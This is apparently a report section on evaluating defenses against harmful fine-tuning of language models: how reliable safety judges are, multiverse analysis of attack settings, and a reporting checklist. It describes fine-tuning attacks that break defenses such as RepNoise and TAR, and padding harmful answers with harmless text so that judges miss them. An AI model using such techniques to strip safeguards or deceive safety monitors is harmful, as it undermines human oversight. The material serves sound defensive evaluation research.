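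Adding harmless text around a harmful answer reduced the judges' accuracy more. WildGuard, the most accurate judge on the original answers, then missed every harmful one. When Eiras and colleagues made the added text long enough, the share of harmful answers that the HarmBench judge missed rose from 12% to 94%. They designed these additions to attack the judge, and a fine-tuning attacker has no reason to do that. But a fine-tuned model may add warnings or unrelated text even if nobody intends to mislead the judge.

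### An audit of answers that a judge had flagged

*A Coin Flip for Safety* tested five kinds of prompt attack on four open models, using 100 requests from HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests. The trained version of StrongREJECT scored the answers. People then labeled 6,642 of the answers it had scored above 0.5 and found only 1,437 of them (22%) harmful.

This number says as much about the attacks as about the judge. One of them, Best-of-N, makes up to 10,000 attempts per request, most of which fail, and even a small false-alarm rate then produces many false alarms. The share of flagged answers that really are harmful, called the judge's precision, is

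$$P=\frac{s\pi}{s\pi+f(1-\pi)}$$

Suppose a judge catches 90% of harmful answers and wrongly flags 10% of safe ones. Its precision, the share of flagged answers that are actually harmful, is 8% when 1% of all answers are harmful and 93% when 60% are. Most answers are harmful after a successful fine-tuning attack, so false alarms matter much less than in this audit and missed harm matters more. We can't tell from the audit how much harm StrongREJECT misses, because people labeled only the answers StrongREJECT had flagged.

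In a second test, the one the title refers to, the researchers sampled 2,746 answers, with equal numbers of harmful and harmless ones for every combination of model and attack, and ran four other judges on them. Most of the judges scored only a little above the 50% expected from guessing. The HarmBench judge was right on 45% of the answers that Llama-3.1-8B gave to unmodified harmful requests and on 58% of those from the larger Gemma model. Changing the score at which a judge flags an answer didn't help much.

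But every answer in the sample had already misled or convinced one judge. The sample left out plain refusals, which judges classify easily and which make up much of an ordinary test. The result is strong evidence that judges do badly on difficult answers, but it doesn't mean their verdicts on a whole test are close to random.

Using several judges did not reliably solve the problem, because they tended to make the same mistakes. On some requests they agreed almost unanimously and were still usually wrong. Keeping only the 41 requests that judges handled best raised their average accuracy to 70%, but left out kinds of harm that are harder to recognize.

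To correct published success rates, the researchers multiplied them by the judge's precision. Best-of-N then dropped from the most successful attack in one comparison to the least successful. This removes false alarms but not misses. The full correction is

$$\pi = mP + (1-m)Q$$

where Q is the share of *unflagged* answers that are harmful. In the invented case, multiplying by precision alone gives 54% for the undefended model and 39.6% for the defended one. The false gain is still 14.4 points, because it comes entirely from missed harm. A team that checks a defense by hand therefore has to read answers that the judge called safe, not just those it flagged.

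### When judges disagree about a model

Beyer and colleagues compared two common judges, HarmBench's classifier and the trained version of StrongREJECT, on 5,269,564 answers without human labels. The attack success rates from the two judges differed by up to 25% for particular attacks and up to 24% for particular models.

The differences between judges varied across the four models in that comparison, even though all four were versions of Mistral 7B. Only a constant difference would cancel out when an evaluator subtracts one model's score from another's. A defended model and its undefended original are also versions of the same model, so their scores may not share a common error either.

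Judge errors can also understate a defense's gain. Beyer and colleagues cite earlier work in which judges raised more false alarms on models protected by circuit breakers. Such models can answer with broken text, which a judge may mistake for harmful content.

They recommend reporting more than one judge and checking about 100 answers by hand for each new attack or defense. In the invented case, if the evaluator labels 100 random answers from *each* model and applies the full correction, the corrected gain has a 95% margin of error of about 10 points. That is precise enough to cast doubt on the false gain of 14.4 points, but not to confirm a true gain of 5 points.

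Judges can disagree about many answers and still agree on which model is safer. In *SHALLOWDEFEND*, Ma, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained models to resist harmful requests spread over several turns of a conversation, and compared six judges on 3,738 conversations. The judges' verdicts correlated only moderately, but the defense kept its lead under all six. On Qwen3-8B, the main judge rated 93.4% of the defended model's final answers safe, against 46.1% for the undefended model. The judge errors in the table above are all far too small to produce that gap. The best rival defense reached 85.7%, and judge errors could matter for a lead of less than 8 points, so the additional judges were a more useful check on that comparison.

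### Judges on fine-tuned models

Most of this evidence comes from jailbreak prompts. The researchers behind *A Coin Flip for Safety* name defenses and tampering with the model among the things they did not test. A few papers have checked judges on fine-tuned models, usually by comparing one judge with another. They often report Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}$$

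Here p_o is the share of verdicts on which the two judges agree, and p_e is the share expected if they gave their verdicts independently. The statistic is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement at chance level.

Cao and colleagues had two language models label the same answers. The judges agreed on 98.7% of 32,256 answers from the original models and models fine-tuned with LoRA (kappa 0.96). They agreed on 93.3% of 5,184 answers from fully fine-tuned models, whose answers were less fluent (kappa 0.86). Disagreement was five times as common after full fine-tuning, so comparing the two methods also means, to a small extent, comparing how well the judge works on each. Their main finding still held with the second judge.

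Agreement was lower in *Beyond Creed* (2026), which used Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek V3.2 to judge models after LoRA fine-tuning. Kappa was 0.81 for Llama models, 0.72 for Gemma and 0.58 for Qwen. Some of this variation may come from differences in the models' overall safety, because kappa drops when one kind of answer is rare, even if the judges' error rates stay the same.

Two judges can also agree because they both fail on the same answers. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* gives examples of fine-tuned models whose incoherent replies make their safety labels unreliable. It isn't clear what a correct label for such replies would be.

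Newer, more capable judges help more when the original judge was unsure than when it was confidently wrong. In *Jev-as-a-Reward* (2026), people labeled 200 answers and found ten harmful ones that an automatic judge had confidently called safe. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 each caught one of the ten, and the older GPT-4o-mini caught none. Among the answers the original judge had been unsure about, GPT-5.6 Sol caught eight of the nine harmful ones and wrongly flagged 25.8% of the harmless ones, while GPT-4o-mini wrongly flagged 58.1%.

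GPT-4o-mini therefore raised many false alarms on those uncertain answers, although it almost never did so in the check of 200 answers in *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment*. The prompts and answers differed, so an evaluator can't apply a judge's error rates from one paper to another. Correcting a defense gain for judge errors would require measuring those errors against human labels separately for a defended and an undefended model after the same fine-tuning attack, and none of these studies did that.

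### Two versions of StrongREJECT on the same attacks

TamperBench, which searches for the most harmful attack settings, more directly tests the effect of changing the judge. Hossain and colleagues scored the attacked models with both versions of StrongREJECT, using GPT-4o-mini to apply the rubric and a small Gemma model as the trained judge.

With the trained judge, as reported earlier, the released TAR model averaged 0.41 and the undefended Llama 3 averaged 0.76, a gain of 0.35. With the rubric, the undefended model averaged 0.85. According to the rubric's separate ratings, TAR refused 38% of the time after the attacks and the undefended model 10%. A refusal scores 0 and no other answer can score above 1, so TAR's rubric average is at most 0.62.

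| Average over malicious attacks | Rubric judge | Trained judge |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct, undefended | 0.85 | 0.76 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct with TAR | At most 0.62 | 0.41 |
| Gain from TAR | At least 0.23 | 0.35 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 0.84 | 0.72 |
| Qwen3-0.6B-Base | 0.76 | 0.65 |

The released TAR model has a substantial average gain under both judges, and the size of the gain may also be the same. If TAR's remaining answers were as specific and convincing as the undefended model's, its rubric average would be about 0.59 and the gain 0.26. If the quality of those answers were about 14% lower, the rubric gain would match the trained judge's 0.35. That is plausible for a model whose general ability is so badly damaged.

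The trained judge scores the three undefended models in the table 0.09 to 0.12 lower than the rubric does. This affects claims that a model stays below a fixed harmfulness threshold, but it largely cancels out in differences between models' scores. For TAR, averaging scores instead of taking the worst case matters more than the choice of judge. Under the rubric, TAR's worst-case score was only 0.12 below the undefended model's 0.88. That gap is about half the smallest average gain consistent with TAR's refusal rate.

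Agreement between the judges is also weaker evidence than it looks, because the Gemma judge learned from scores the rubric produced. Any systematic mistake in the rubric scores is likely to appear in both judges' scores. A judge that works differently, or a sample of human labels for outputs from the TAR and undefended models, would be a more independent check.

### Models that look safe because they are incapable

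StrongREJECT gives low scores to vague and unconvincing answers, so a low score can reflect incompetence rather than resistance to tampering. In the table, the smallest Qwen model scores 0.08 lower on the rubric than the larger one, mostly because its answers are less specific and less convincing. The two models refused almost equally often, 12% of the time for the small model and 10% for the large one. With answers of equal quality, that difference would lower the score by only about 0.02.

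Fine-tuning can reverse this effect by making a model more coherent. In the early version of the benchmark, Mistral-7B-Base had a harmfulness score of only 0.33 before any attack. Hossain and colleagues found that four of the ten answers they read from the base model were incoherent, compared with none of ten after a LoRA attack. Part of any rise in the base model's harmfulness score would therefore reflect its new ability to answer coherently, and a score from 0 to 1 doesn't separate this from a loss of safety.

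The separate ratings help to distinguish real refusals from poor answers. TAR's higher refusal rate suggests that some of its gain is a real tendency to refuse, but the rubric allows only a yes-or-no verdict on refusal, and some of TAR's apparent refusals may be off-topic or broken text. The other released defenses that Hossain and colleagues examined this way, including Triplet and circuit breakers, refused about as often as the undefended model after the attacks, so any gain they have must come from less specific or less convincing answers.

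A capability limit addresses part of this problem, but readers still can't tell from it why a harmfulness score is low. Across TamperBench's attacks, changes in StrongREJECT and MMLU-Pro scores had a rank correlation of −0.39, which is too weak to use one score in place of the other.

### How well different safety tests agree

Replacing the whole safety test changes both the questions and the judge. Hossain and colleagues measured how much scores on four tests changed in 48 combinations of model and attack, then calculated the Spearman correlation between the changes on StrongREJECT and those on each of the other tests. This correlation compares only the order of the changes. It is 1 when two tests rank all the combinations identically and about 0 when their rankings are unrelated.

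To make the correlations easier to interpret, the last column estimates how often the two tests would disagree about which of two randomly chosen combinations did more damage. The estimate assumes the changes roughly follow a joint normal distribution.

| Test compared with StrongREJECT | What it measures | Correlation | Opposite order |
|---|---|---|---|
| JailbreakBench | Success on 100 harmful requests | 0.71 | 24% |
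| SafetyGap | Help with biological, chemical and cyber attacks | 0.66 | 26% |
| Policy-Eval | Violations of usage policies, on a graded scale | 0.54 | 31% |

The tests agree well enough to identify the most damaging attacks, but not to judge small differences, since even the best-matched pair would disagree on about one in four comparisons. The correlations also cover very different models and attacks, and some of the agreement arises because strong attacks raise every score. A defense gain is measured by comparing two versions of one model under the same attack, which removes that shared variation, so the tests may agree less about gains than these correlations suggest.

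## Running every reasonable combination of choices

The learning rate, the data, the seed and the judge can each change the measured gain from a defense, and the effect of one sometimes depends on another. Tests that vary one choice at a time can miss these interactions. About fifteen years ago, psychologists realized that their findings had a similar problem and depended heavily on choices that readers never saw. Some responded by running all the reasonable analyses and reporting every result.

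### How free choices produce false findings

Researcher degrees of freedom are the defensible choices a researcher can make between asking a question and reporting a result. Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2011) introduced the term in *False-Positive Psychology*. They simulated 15,000 experiments in which the groups did not really differ, so a standard test should find a "significant" difference 5% of the time. They then counted how often leaving certain choices open let at least one version of the analysis produce such a false positive.

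| Choice left open | False findings |
|---|---|
| None | 5% |
| Two outcome measures, or their average | 9.5% |
| Ten more observations per group if the first test finds nothing | 7.7% |
| Whether and how to take gender into account | 11.7% |
| Whether to drop one of three conditions | 12.6% |
| All four | 60.7% |

None of these choices looks improper, but a researcher who leaves all four open is more likely than not to find an effect that doesn't exist. To demonstrate this, Simmons and colleagues had 20 students listen to either "When I'm Sixty-Four" or an instrumental track. After adjusting for the age of each student's father, they found that the Beatles song had made listeners almost a year and a half younger (p = 0.04).

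The same thing can happen with a defense that does nothing. Suppose that harmfulness scores vary between seeds with a standard deviation of 0.04, roughly what Fraser and colleagues found, and that a developer runs each model once per dataset. The gain on each dataset then varies around zero with a standard deviation of 0.04 × √2 ≈ 0.057. On average, the best of four datasets will show a gain of about 0.06, and the best of twelve combinations of dataset and length will show about 0.09. Picking the best result could therefore explain many of the small gains in the literature, but not RepNoise's 0.58. A defense with a large gain may really work at the reported settings but fail at others.

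This problem can arise even when a researcher runs only one analysis. Gelman and Loken (2013), in *The garden of forking paths*, distinguish a test chosen in advance, T(y; φ), from one whose details depend on the data, T(y; φ(y)), where y is the data and φ stands for all the choices in the analysis. In the second case, the researcher would have run a different test if the data had come out differently, so the usual error rate no longer applies.

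One of Gelman and Loken's examples is a paper on whether the effect of physical strength on men's views about redistributing wealth depends on their social status. In the American sample, the effect was not significant on the scale used in the Danish part of the study. It became significant after the researchers removed two questions that fitted poorly with the others. The removal may have been sensible, and the researchers disclosed it, but they might not have looked for poor questions if the full scale had given the expected result. Gelman and Loken can't show what the researchers would have done with other data, and they admit that their criticism may therefore seem unfair.

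A developer of a defense can easily end up in this position. If the defended model breaks down at a high learning rate, the developer can reasonably conclude that the rate is unsuitable for fine-tuning and leave it out, but would probably have kept the result if the defense had held.

### From one analysis to all of them

A multiverse analysis makes the alternatives visible. Steegen, Tuerlinckx and colleagues (2016), in *Increasing Transparency Through a Multiverse Analysis*, point out that raw data can give rise to many data sets, depending on how the researcher excludes, transforms and codes them. They propose analyzing all the reasonable ones. If a study involves k choices with n₁, n₂, …, n_k options, the multiverse has

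$$N = n_1 \times n_2 \times \dots \times n_k$$

members, one for each combination.

*Increasing transparency through a multiverse analysis (and a few other things)* (Tuerlinckx, Vanpaemel and colleagues, 2019) applies this method to a study that had linked women's fertility to their religiosity, with opposite effects in single women and women in relationships. The original analysis gave p = 0.012, but the result depended heavily on the choices, above all on who counted as single. A woman who is dating but doesn't live with her partner could reasonably go in either group.

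*Specification curve analysis* (Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson, 2020) added a standard way to display and test such results. A specification is one complete set of choices. The researcher lists the specifications that are justified, statistically valid and not redundant, then plots their estimates from lowest to highest. Marks below the curve show which options produced each estimate, so a reader can see, for example, whether all the high estimates share an option. The last step is a joint test of all the specifications, which estimates how often a curve like this would appear if there were no effect. Simonsohn and colleagues applied the method to three published findings. One was robust, another was weak, and the third, that hurricanes with female names kill more people, was not robust at all.

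### Optimizers and learning rates

Bell and Kampman (2021), in *Perspectives on Machine Learning from Psychology's Reproducibility Crisis*, suggested doing the same with hyperparameters. This is harder in machine learning because each new learning rate requires a new training run, whereas a psychologist can reanalyze the same data in seconds. The learning rate can also take infinitely many values.

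*Modeling the Machine Learning Multiverse* (Bell, Kampman and colleagues, 2022) dealt with this by training a limited number of models and predicting the results for the rest. It studied a dispute over optimizers, the rules that turn a gradient into a change in the weights. An earlier paper had reported that an older optimizer, stochastic gradient descent with momentum (SGD), beat the popular Adam. Two replications then removed SGD's advantage by tuning ε, a small constant in Adam that most people ignore. A single setting at which Adam does as well is enough to refute a general claim that SGD is better, just as the re-tests of RepNoise and TAR were enough to refute general claims about those defenses, but it doesn't show which optimizer is usually better.

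The researchers let the learning rate vary from 10⁻⁴ to 1 and ε from 10⁻¹¹ to 10⁻⁴, and measured the difference in accuracy between the two optimizers on an image-recognition task. They spread their first settings evenly over this space with a Sobol sequence, which leaves fewer gaps than random sampling. They then fitted a Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts the result at every untested setting together with a variance σ² expressing its uncertainty. The next setting to test was the one that would most reduce the total uncertainty:

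$$x^* = \arg\min_x \int \sigma^2\big(p \mid X \cup \{x\}\big)\, dp$$

Here X is the set of settings already tested, x is a candidate, and the integral adds up the remaining variance over all settings p. Choosing settings this way covered the space in three batches of 32.

SGD did better over a broad range of learning rates from about 10⁻³ up, and Adam did better below that range and, less certainly, above it. The learning rate accounted for about 99% of the variation in the difference between the two optimizers, and ε for almost none. Either side of the dispute could therefore get the result it expected by choosing a suitable learning rate. The experiment used one network and one dataset, so the learning rate at which SGD overtakes Adam could well be different for other models.

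This method explores the range of settings, whereas TamperBench's search program concentrates on the most harmful settings it has found. Bell and colleagues show the difference with a simple classifier that has two hyperparameters. The optimizing search suggested a single good region, but an exploring search with the same number of trials showed that this region was part of a long plateau. Optimizing is therefore better for finding the worst case, while exploring is better for learning under which conditions a defense works.

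### Specification curves for safety scores

*Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) drew specification curves for the safety of deployed models and did not fine-tune them. It compared six models' answers when asked directly with their answers when run in each of three scaffolds, programs that organize how a model works on a task. ReAct lets the model reason in steps and use simple tools, the multi-agent scaffold has a second copy of the model criticize the answer, and map-reduce splits a question into parts and combines the partial answers. The experiment scored 60,112 answers on four benchmarks for bias, truthfulness, flattery and needless refusal.

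The main curve has 18 specifications, one for each combination of three benchmark selections, three model selections, and two ways of treating answers that the scoring program could not read.

| Scaffold | Change in safe answers | Significant in |
|---|---|---|
| Map-reduce | −7.3 points | 18 of 18 |
| Multi-agent | −0.8 points | 15 of 18 |
| ReAct | −0.8 points | 12 of 18 |

The conclusion about map-reduce held up, since map-reduce lowered the odds of a safe answer in every specification, by 27% to 49%. In a broader curve that varied nine choices, it lowered measured safety in 249 of 256 specifications, and the drop was statistically significant in 233 of them.

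The other two effects did not remain statistically significant, and both also lost significance when Gringras left out Claude Opus 4.6. Even the direction of the multi-agent scaffold's effect was unstable, because 74.2% of specifications in the broader curve showed a significant improvement. Both average effects are small, and on the full data they lie within the margin of two percentage points that he had set before the experiment.

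The map-reduce result also shows that an effect can survive these checks partly for reasons other than a change in safety. Three of the four benchmarks are multiple-choice tests, and when map-reduce splits a question, the partial questions usually lose the answer options. Putting the options back recovered 40% to 91% of the loss in four of the five models tested and none in the fifth. Anyone who measures safety this way will see the drop, but much of it comes from the missing options rather than a less safe model. Similarly, a defense's gain could survive every judge and dataset because the defended model can no longer write coherent answers.

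### What AI analysts add

Listing and running hundreds of specifications takes a lot of work, and AI agents can now do much of it. In *When AI Analysts Disagree*, Gao and Xiao (2026) gave 150 agents the same stock-market data and six hypotheses. The agents disagreed much as human analysts do, mostly because of a few identifiable choices. For one hypothesis, the choice between measuring trading volume in dollars or in shares explained 95% of the variation. Written reviews by other agents hardly changed the spread of results. Showing the agents the top-rated reports reduced the spread sharply, but largely because the agents imitated those reports.

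Gao and Xiao then had agents build multiverses for ten published papers, producing 1,755 estimates in total at a cost of tens of dollars per paper. The published effects mostly kept their direction but often lost statistical significance.

When analyses are easy to run, it is also easier to select a convenient one. *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (Bertran, Fogliato and Wu, 2026) ran 4,946 AI analyses of three datasets, varying the language model and the instructions about the analyst's attitude. The share of analyses supporting the hypothesis was 34 to 66 percentage points higher for the analyst most eager to confirm it than for the most skeptical one. The gap remained among analyses that an AI auditor judged sound.

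For a fine-tuning defense, agents could propose options, write the code and check each other's work, but the training runs would still be the main expense.

### A multiverse for one defense

Suppose an evaluator wants to test one defended model whose weights are public. A reasonable set of options might look like this.

| Choice | Options | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Learning rate | Spread evenly over the range in which training works | 6 |
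| Length | 250, 500, 1,000 and 3,000 steps | 4 |
| Dataset | Two harmful, two harmless | 4 |
| Adaptation method | LoRA, full fine-tuning | 2 |
| Seed | Any five | 5 |
| Judge | Two different rubrics, one trained classifier | 3 |
| Prompt template | Three common layouts | 3 |
| Decoding | Most probable token, random sampling | 2 |

The first five rows give 6 × 4 × 4 × 2 × 5 = 960 fine-tuning runs. The last three give 3 × 3 × 2 = 18 ways to score each run, for a total of 17,280 results. Measuring a gain takes twice as many results, because the undefended model has to go through the same attacks.

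The evaluator should not simply average these numbers. An attacker picks the most harmful run, so the summary starts with a maximum. For each scoring e, with f_e as the harmfulness score it produces, the evaluator computes

$$W_e(M) = \max_{s \in S_\kappa(M)} f_e(M(s)) \qquad\text{and}\qquad G_e = W_e(M) - W_e(M^*)$$

where S_κ(M) is the set of runs that stay within the capability limit. G_e is the worst-case gain under that scoring. The 960 runs of each model shrink to one number per scoring, which leaves 18 gains, and the evaluator reports their lowest, middle and highest values.

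Anyone who has the weights can also choose the template and the decoding method. For a security claim, the maximum should therefore cover those as well, so that only the three judges remain. In an invented example, the results might be:

| Judge | Undefended, worst case | Defended, worst case | Worst-case gain | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.86 | 0.78 | 0.08 | 0.31 |
| B | 0.77 | 0.63 | 0.14 | 0.27 |
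| C | 0.91 | 0.89 | 0.02 | 0.35 |

The worst-case gain lies between 0.02 and 0.14, depending on the judge. Under all three judges, the defense helps a little against the best attack, but much less than the average gain of about 0.31 implies. Taking the maximum over judges too would leave only judge C, which gives both models the highest scores. An attacker does not benefit from a strict judge, so there is no reason to prefer judge C's scores.

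Luck inflates the highest score among 960 runs more than the highest among 40. If all the runs were equally harmful, the highest score would on average be about 3.2 standard deviations of measurement error above the true value with 960 runs, and 2.16 with 40. The evaluator should therefore set aside half of the test questions and use them to score the worst run again.

The full grid is also useful to readers with other threat models. A fine-tuning provider that allows only the two lowest learning rates and the two shortest lengths can take the maximum over the 160 runs that fit those limits. Someone interested in accidents can look at the harmless datasets alone and weight the settings by how often customers use them. Readers can't work out either result from a single worst-case score or average.

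### Cutting the cost

The evaluator can cover all four training lengths with one 3,000-step run by saving checkpoints at 250, 500 and 1,000 steps. This reduces 960 runs to 240 but cuts training steps per model by only 37%, from 1.14 million to 720,000. At about one cent per step, roughly the hardware rental cost per step of the 10,000-step attack in *Deep Ignorance*, the cost per model falls from $11,400 to $7,200. Checkpoints replace shorter runs exactly only if the learning rate stays constant after a fixed warm-up, since a decaying schedule depends on the planned length.

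Scoring may well take more compute than training. With 500 test questions, the 960 checkpoints, three templates and two decoding methods produce 2.88 million answers per model. The three judges can score the same answers, but they still have to produce 8.64 million verdicts.

A two-stage design avoids most of this work. The evaluator first scores every checkpoint on 100 questions with one template and one decoding method, which takes 96,000 answers. The full scoring then covers only the 50 most harmful checkpoints and 50 others drawn at random, which takes another 300,000. The total is about a seventh of the original number of answers. The random checkpoints are included because the first judge may have missed harm that another judge would catch, and because the most harmful checkpoints alone would greatly overstate the average harm.

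The evaluator can also use fewer seeds. The 240 long runs cover 48 combinations of learning rate, dataset and adaptation method, with five seeds each. Running each combination once, then repeating the ten most harmful with four more seeds, takes 88 runs. But a combination that breaks the defense in 30% of runs looks safe on its first run 70% of the time, and the evaluator may never repeat it.

Leaving out combinations of dataset and adaptation method would be a worse way to reduce the number of runs. Designs that test a balanced fraction of the combinations usually assume that the effects of each choice add up. In experiments by Gong and colleagues, switching from full fine-tuning to LoRA made one ten-example dataset much less harmful and another much more harmful, which adding separate effects could not have predicted. A Gaussian process is better suited to the learning rate and the length,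 where nearby settings tend to give similar results.

Any design that runs only a sample of the combinations estimates an average more reliably than a maximum. If 12 of the 240 long runs break the defense, a random quarter of the runs has about a 3% chance of including none of them. If only three do, the chance is 42%.

Three published evaluations each cover part of such a grid. TamperBench samples only 40 settings per attack, usually with one run each. Zloczower and colleagues used one dataset, one seed and one judge, and Gong and colleagues tested mostly undefended models. It is unclear whether anyone has published a full multiverse analysis of a fine-tuning defense.

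### Who decides what is reasonable

In a multiverse analysis, researchers no longer choose a single analysis, but they still choose which analyses to include. *Crowdsourcing multiverse analyses* (2025) notes that they can add or omit some selectively, and proposes that a larger group compile the options. Choosing the options before seeing any results also helps. Gringras registered 29 kinds of choices in advance, though one of his two curves varied only three kinds and the other only nine.

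Only the evaluator's options need to be reasonable when testing a fine-tuning attack, because the attacker's options should include everything the threat model allows, even if it looks odd to a researcher.

Any list of choices will still be incomplete. *ForkSCOPE* (Balaji, Yeltekin and Zheng, 2026) describes a tool that finds choices by reading the code of finished analyses instead of starting from a list. They note that about a third of the 1,120 decisions Bertran and colleagues recovered from their AI analysts did not fit the categories set up beforehand. In a fine-tuning test, such a decision might be whether the loss includes padding, which few people would have listed before Qi and colleagues found it in the RepNoise code.

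A multiverse analysis can't reveal an error that all its specifications share. In a side experiment, Gringras found a gap of 48 percentage points between two agent frameworks. The scoring program searched for a capital letter as the answer and accepted the pronoun "I" from replies such as "I can determine that". He found the error by reading the raw answers, not from the specification curve, and correcting it reduced the gap to 15 points.

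### When poor options dilute the result

Adding more options to the list doesn't always improve the analysis. Balaji and colleagues cite the criticism that a multiverse full of arbitrary options becomes a "black hole" that supports no conclusion. Suppose a defense fails at two of six learning rates. If the evaluator adds six rates that are too low to change the model, the share of failures drops from a third to a sixth, although the defense is no better. The worst case stays the same, which is a good reason to use the worst case for the attacker's choices.

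Adding another judge can widen the spread over the evaluator's choices but never narrow it. Gringras compared a language-model judge with a keyword rule for detecting refusals. Using the rule would have created, reversed or overstated four of his five exploratory findings. In one of them, it turned an increase of 3.6 points into a drop of 14.2 points. An evaluator who included the rule as an equal option would mistake its faults for fragility in the findings.

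Critics as well as developers can exploit evaluation choices. *Replicator degrees of freedom allow publication of misleading failures to replicate* (Bryan et al., 2019) argues that people who re-test a finding can also make misleading choices. A re-tester who adds enough poor judges can make even a reliable defense look unreliable.

Gao and Xiao guard against poor options by having a separate agent judge whether each one is valid before anyone computes an estimate. In three of the ten papers, the agent rejected the choice behind the paper's main result. The original researchers might dispute the agent's judgments, so readers need to see the rejected options too.

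### A share of results is not a probability

The percentage of results in which a defense shows a gain depends on which combinations the evaluator chose, and adding easy settings raises it. If a defense shows a gain in 90% of 17,280 results, that doesn't mean it will work with a probability of 90%. The evaluator didn't draw the combinations at random from the attacks that will happen, and an attacker will look for the other 10%.

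The number of results also exaggerates the amount of evidence. Results from the same models tend to rise and fall together. If any two of N results have a correlation of ρ, their average is only as precise as that of

$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{N}{1 + (N-1)\rho}$$

independent results. With ρ = 0.5, the 17,280 results are worth about two.

All the runs start from one of two models, one defended and one undefended, so they don't show how the results vary with the random seed used to train the defense. They can support a claim about the released weights, but not about the training method.

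The joint test in a specification curve analysis addresses this, but it needs more models. For a defense, the evaluator could train k defended and k undefended models with different seeds and put each through the same attacks. If the defense did nothing, the labels "defended" and "undefended" would be interchangeable. The evaluator can therefore reassign them in every possible way and count how often the summary looks at least as favorable as the real one. There are

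$$\binom{2k}{k}$$

ways to assign the labels. With one model of each kind there are only two, so even a perfect result would happen by chance half the time. With three of each there are 20, and the smallest possible p-value is 0.05. At 240 long runs per model, that takes 1,440 runs, so an evaluator with a fixed budget may learn more about a training method from a smaller grid on six models than from the full grid on two.

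## What a paper on a defense should report

Few laboratories can run every reasonable combination of attack settings and judges, but any developer can report which combinations they ran, how they chose them and what the worst result was. Three groups have published advice on this. Carlini and colleagues wrote a checklist for image classifiers in 2019, Qi and colleagues ended their re-tests of RepNoise and TAR with three demands, and Beyer and colleagues wrote guidelines for testing language models against harmful prompts. None of these covers everything that a test of a fine-tuning defense needs.

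### Three sets of recommendations

The 2019 checklist is the most detailed. Each item was included because it would have exposed several known faulty evaluations. The checklist still warns developers not to follow it blindly, because a useless defense could satisfy every item and some of the strongest defenses known at the time failed at least one.

Qi and colleagues ask developers to state whether a defense resists harmless changes, a limited set of attacks or any adversary. They also want attacks designed for each defense, and standardized evaluations that cover several seeds, several safety metrics and many tests of usefulness. Beyer and colleagues deal mostly with measurement, including test set size and judge reliability.

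| Topic | Carlini and colleagues | Qi and colleagues | Beyer and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threat model | Attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities | Which changes the defense resists | No recommendation |
| Adaptive attacks | Yes | Yes | Mentioned as a lesson from other fields |
| Attack budget | Curve of success against budget | No demand | Equal budgets or equal success rates |
| Randomness | Several random starting points | Several seeds | Error ranges, several sampled answers |
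| Judge | Not covered | Several metrics | Several judges, about 100 answers checked by hand |
| Cost to ordinary users | Accuracy without an attack | Many tests of usefulness | Refusals of harmless requests |
| Release | Model and code | No demand | Implementation details, judge setup |

All three recommend that developers measure how much worse a defense makes the model for ordinary users. Many of the gaps in their recommendations come from the subject each group was writing about. The 2019 checklist covers image classifiers, whose labels are either right or wrong, so it doesn't need to discuss judges. The guidelines from Beyer and colleagues don't cover the length of training because prompt attacks don't change the weights. None of the three recommends an equally thorough search on the undefended model, or a limit on how much ability an attacked model may lose.

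The demands for adaptive attacks and for standardized evaluations also conflict somewhat, because an attack designed for one defense isn't standard. One way around this is to standardize what developers report and leave the choice of attack open.

### How a safe's rating limits its claim

Qi and colleagues cite burglary-resistance ratings for safes as an example of how to word a limited claim. In ULSE's *Standard for Burglary-Resistant Safes* (2005), the TL-15 class covers attacks on the door and front face only. A buyer who wants the whole body tested needs a different class, TL-15X6 (KL Security, *UL 687 Burglary Safe*).

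The test also sets a time limit and defines success. According to American Security Safes' *A TL Rated Safe Guide*, two testers have 15 minutes to open the door or make a hole of at least six square inches, and the clock runs only while they are using their tools. American Security Safes' *UL Rated Safes* explains that testers study the drawings first and get about 20 minutes to plan, an advantage that few burglars have.

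A fine-tuning defense could be rated much as a safe is, by the training methods an attacker may use, the number of training steps the defense withstands, and the harmfulness threshold that counts as a break. The rating would cover only the methods tested. TAR's tests, for example, mostly used full fine-tuning, and LoRA broke the defense.

Developers of fine-tuning defenses usually test their own work, and outside checks may be rare. In 2019, Carlini and colleagues counted about one paper re-testing image defenses for every ten that proposed one. A paper on a defense therefore has to report enough information for outsiders to repeat its tests.

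### Ten items

The standard below combines the three sets of recommendations with lessons from later experiments. The last column shows which items the sources recommend and which this report infers from their results.

| Report | Failure it would have caught | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Threat model, with a budget in steps and examples | RepNoise's unstated limit on learning rates | Carlini and colleagues, Qi and colleagues; the two units are inferred |
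| 2. Undefended model, tuned and attacked with equal effort | A gain from rehearsal that vanished once Kim and colleagues tuned the undefended model | Carlini and colleagues and Zloczower and colleagues for the comparison; equal effort is inferred |
| 3. Ranges searched and number of trials | TAR's failure under a gentler schedule, found by Qi and colleagues | Carlini and colleagues for the settings; the number of trials is inferred |
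| 4. At least five seeds, with the worst shown | RepNoise's single seed, in the same re-tests | Qi and colleagues for several seeds; the number is inferred |
| 5. Curves of harmfulness and ability during training | Defenses that Zloczower and colleagues wore down with longer attacks | Zloczower and colleagues |
| 6. Fresh attack data and test questions | The overlap between RepNoise's training and test data | Beyer and colleagues for separate data; re-scoring the worst run is inferred |
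| 7. Two or more judges, checked against human labels | Judges that missed more harm when Eiras and colleagues changed the style of answers | Beyer and colleagues; labels for both models are inferred |
| 8. Results by attack type before any average | The two LoRA attacks hidden in TAR's average | Qi and colleagues for the worst cases; the order is inferred |
| 9. Losses before any attack, including needless refusals | TAR's near-total loss of grade-school math | All three |
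| 10. The tested model and the code | The padding error in RepNoise's code | Carlini and colleagues |

A paper should give the budget in both units because batch sizes differ so much between papers. O'Brien and colleagues found one earlier paper that described extensive fine-tuning attacks without giving the number of examples, the batch size or the number of steps, so nobody can compare other results with its own.

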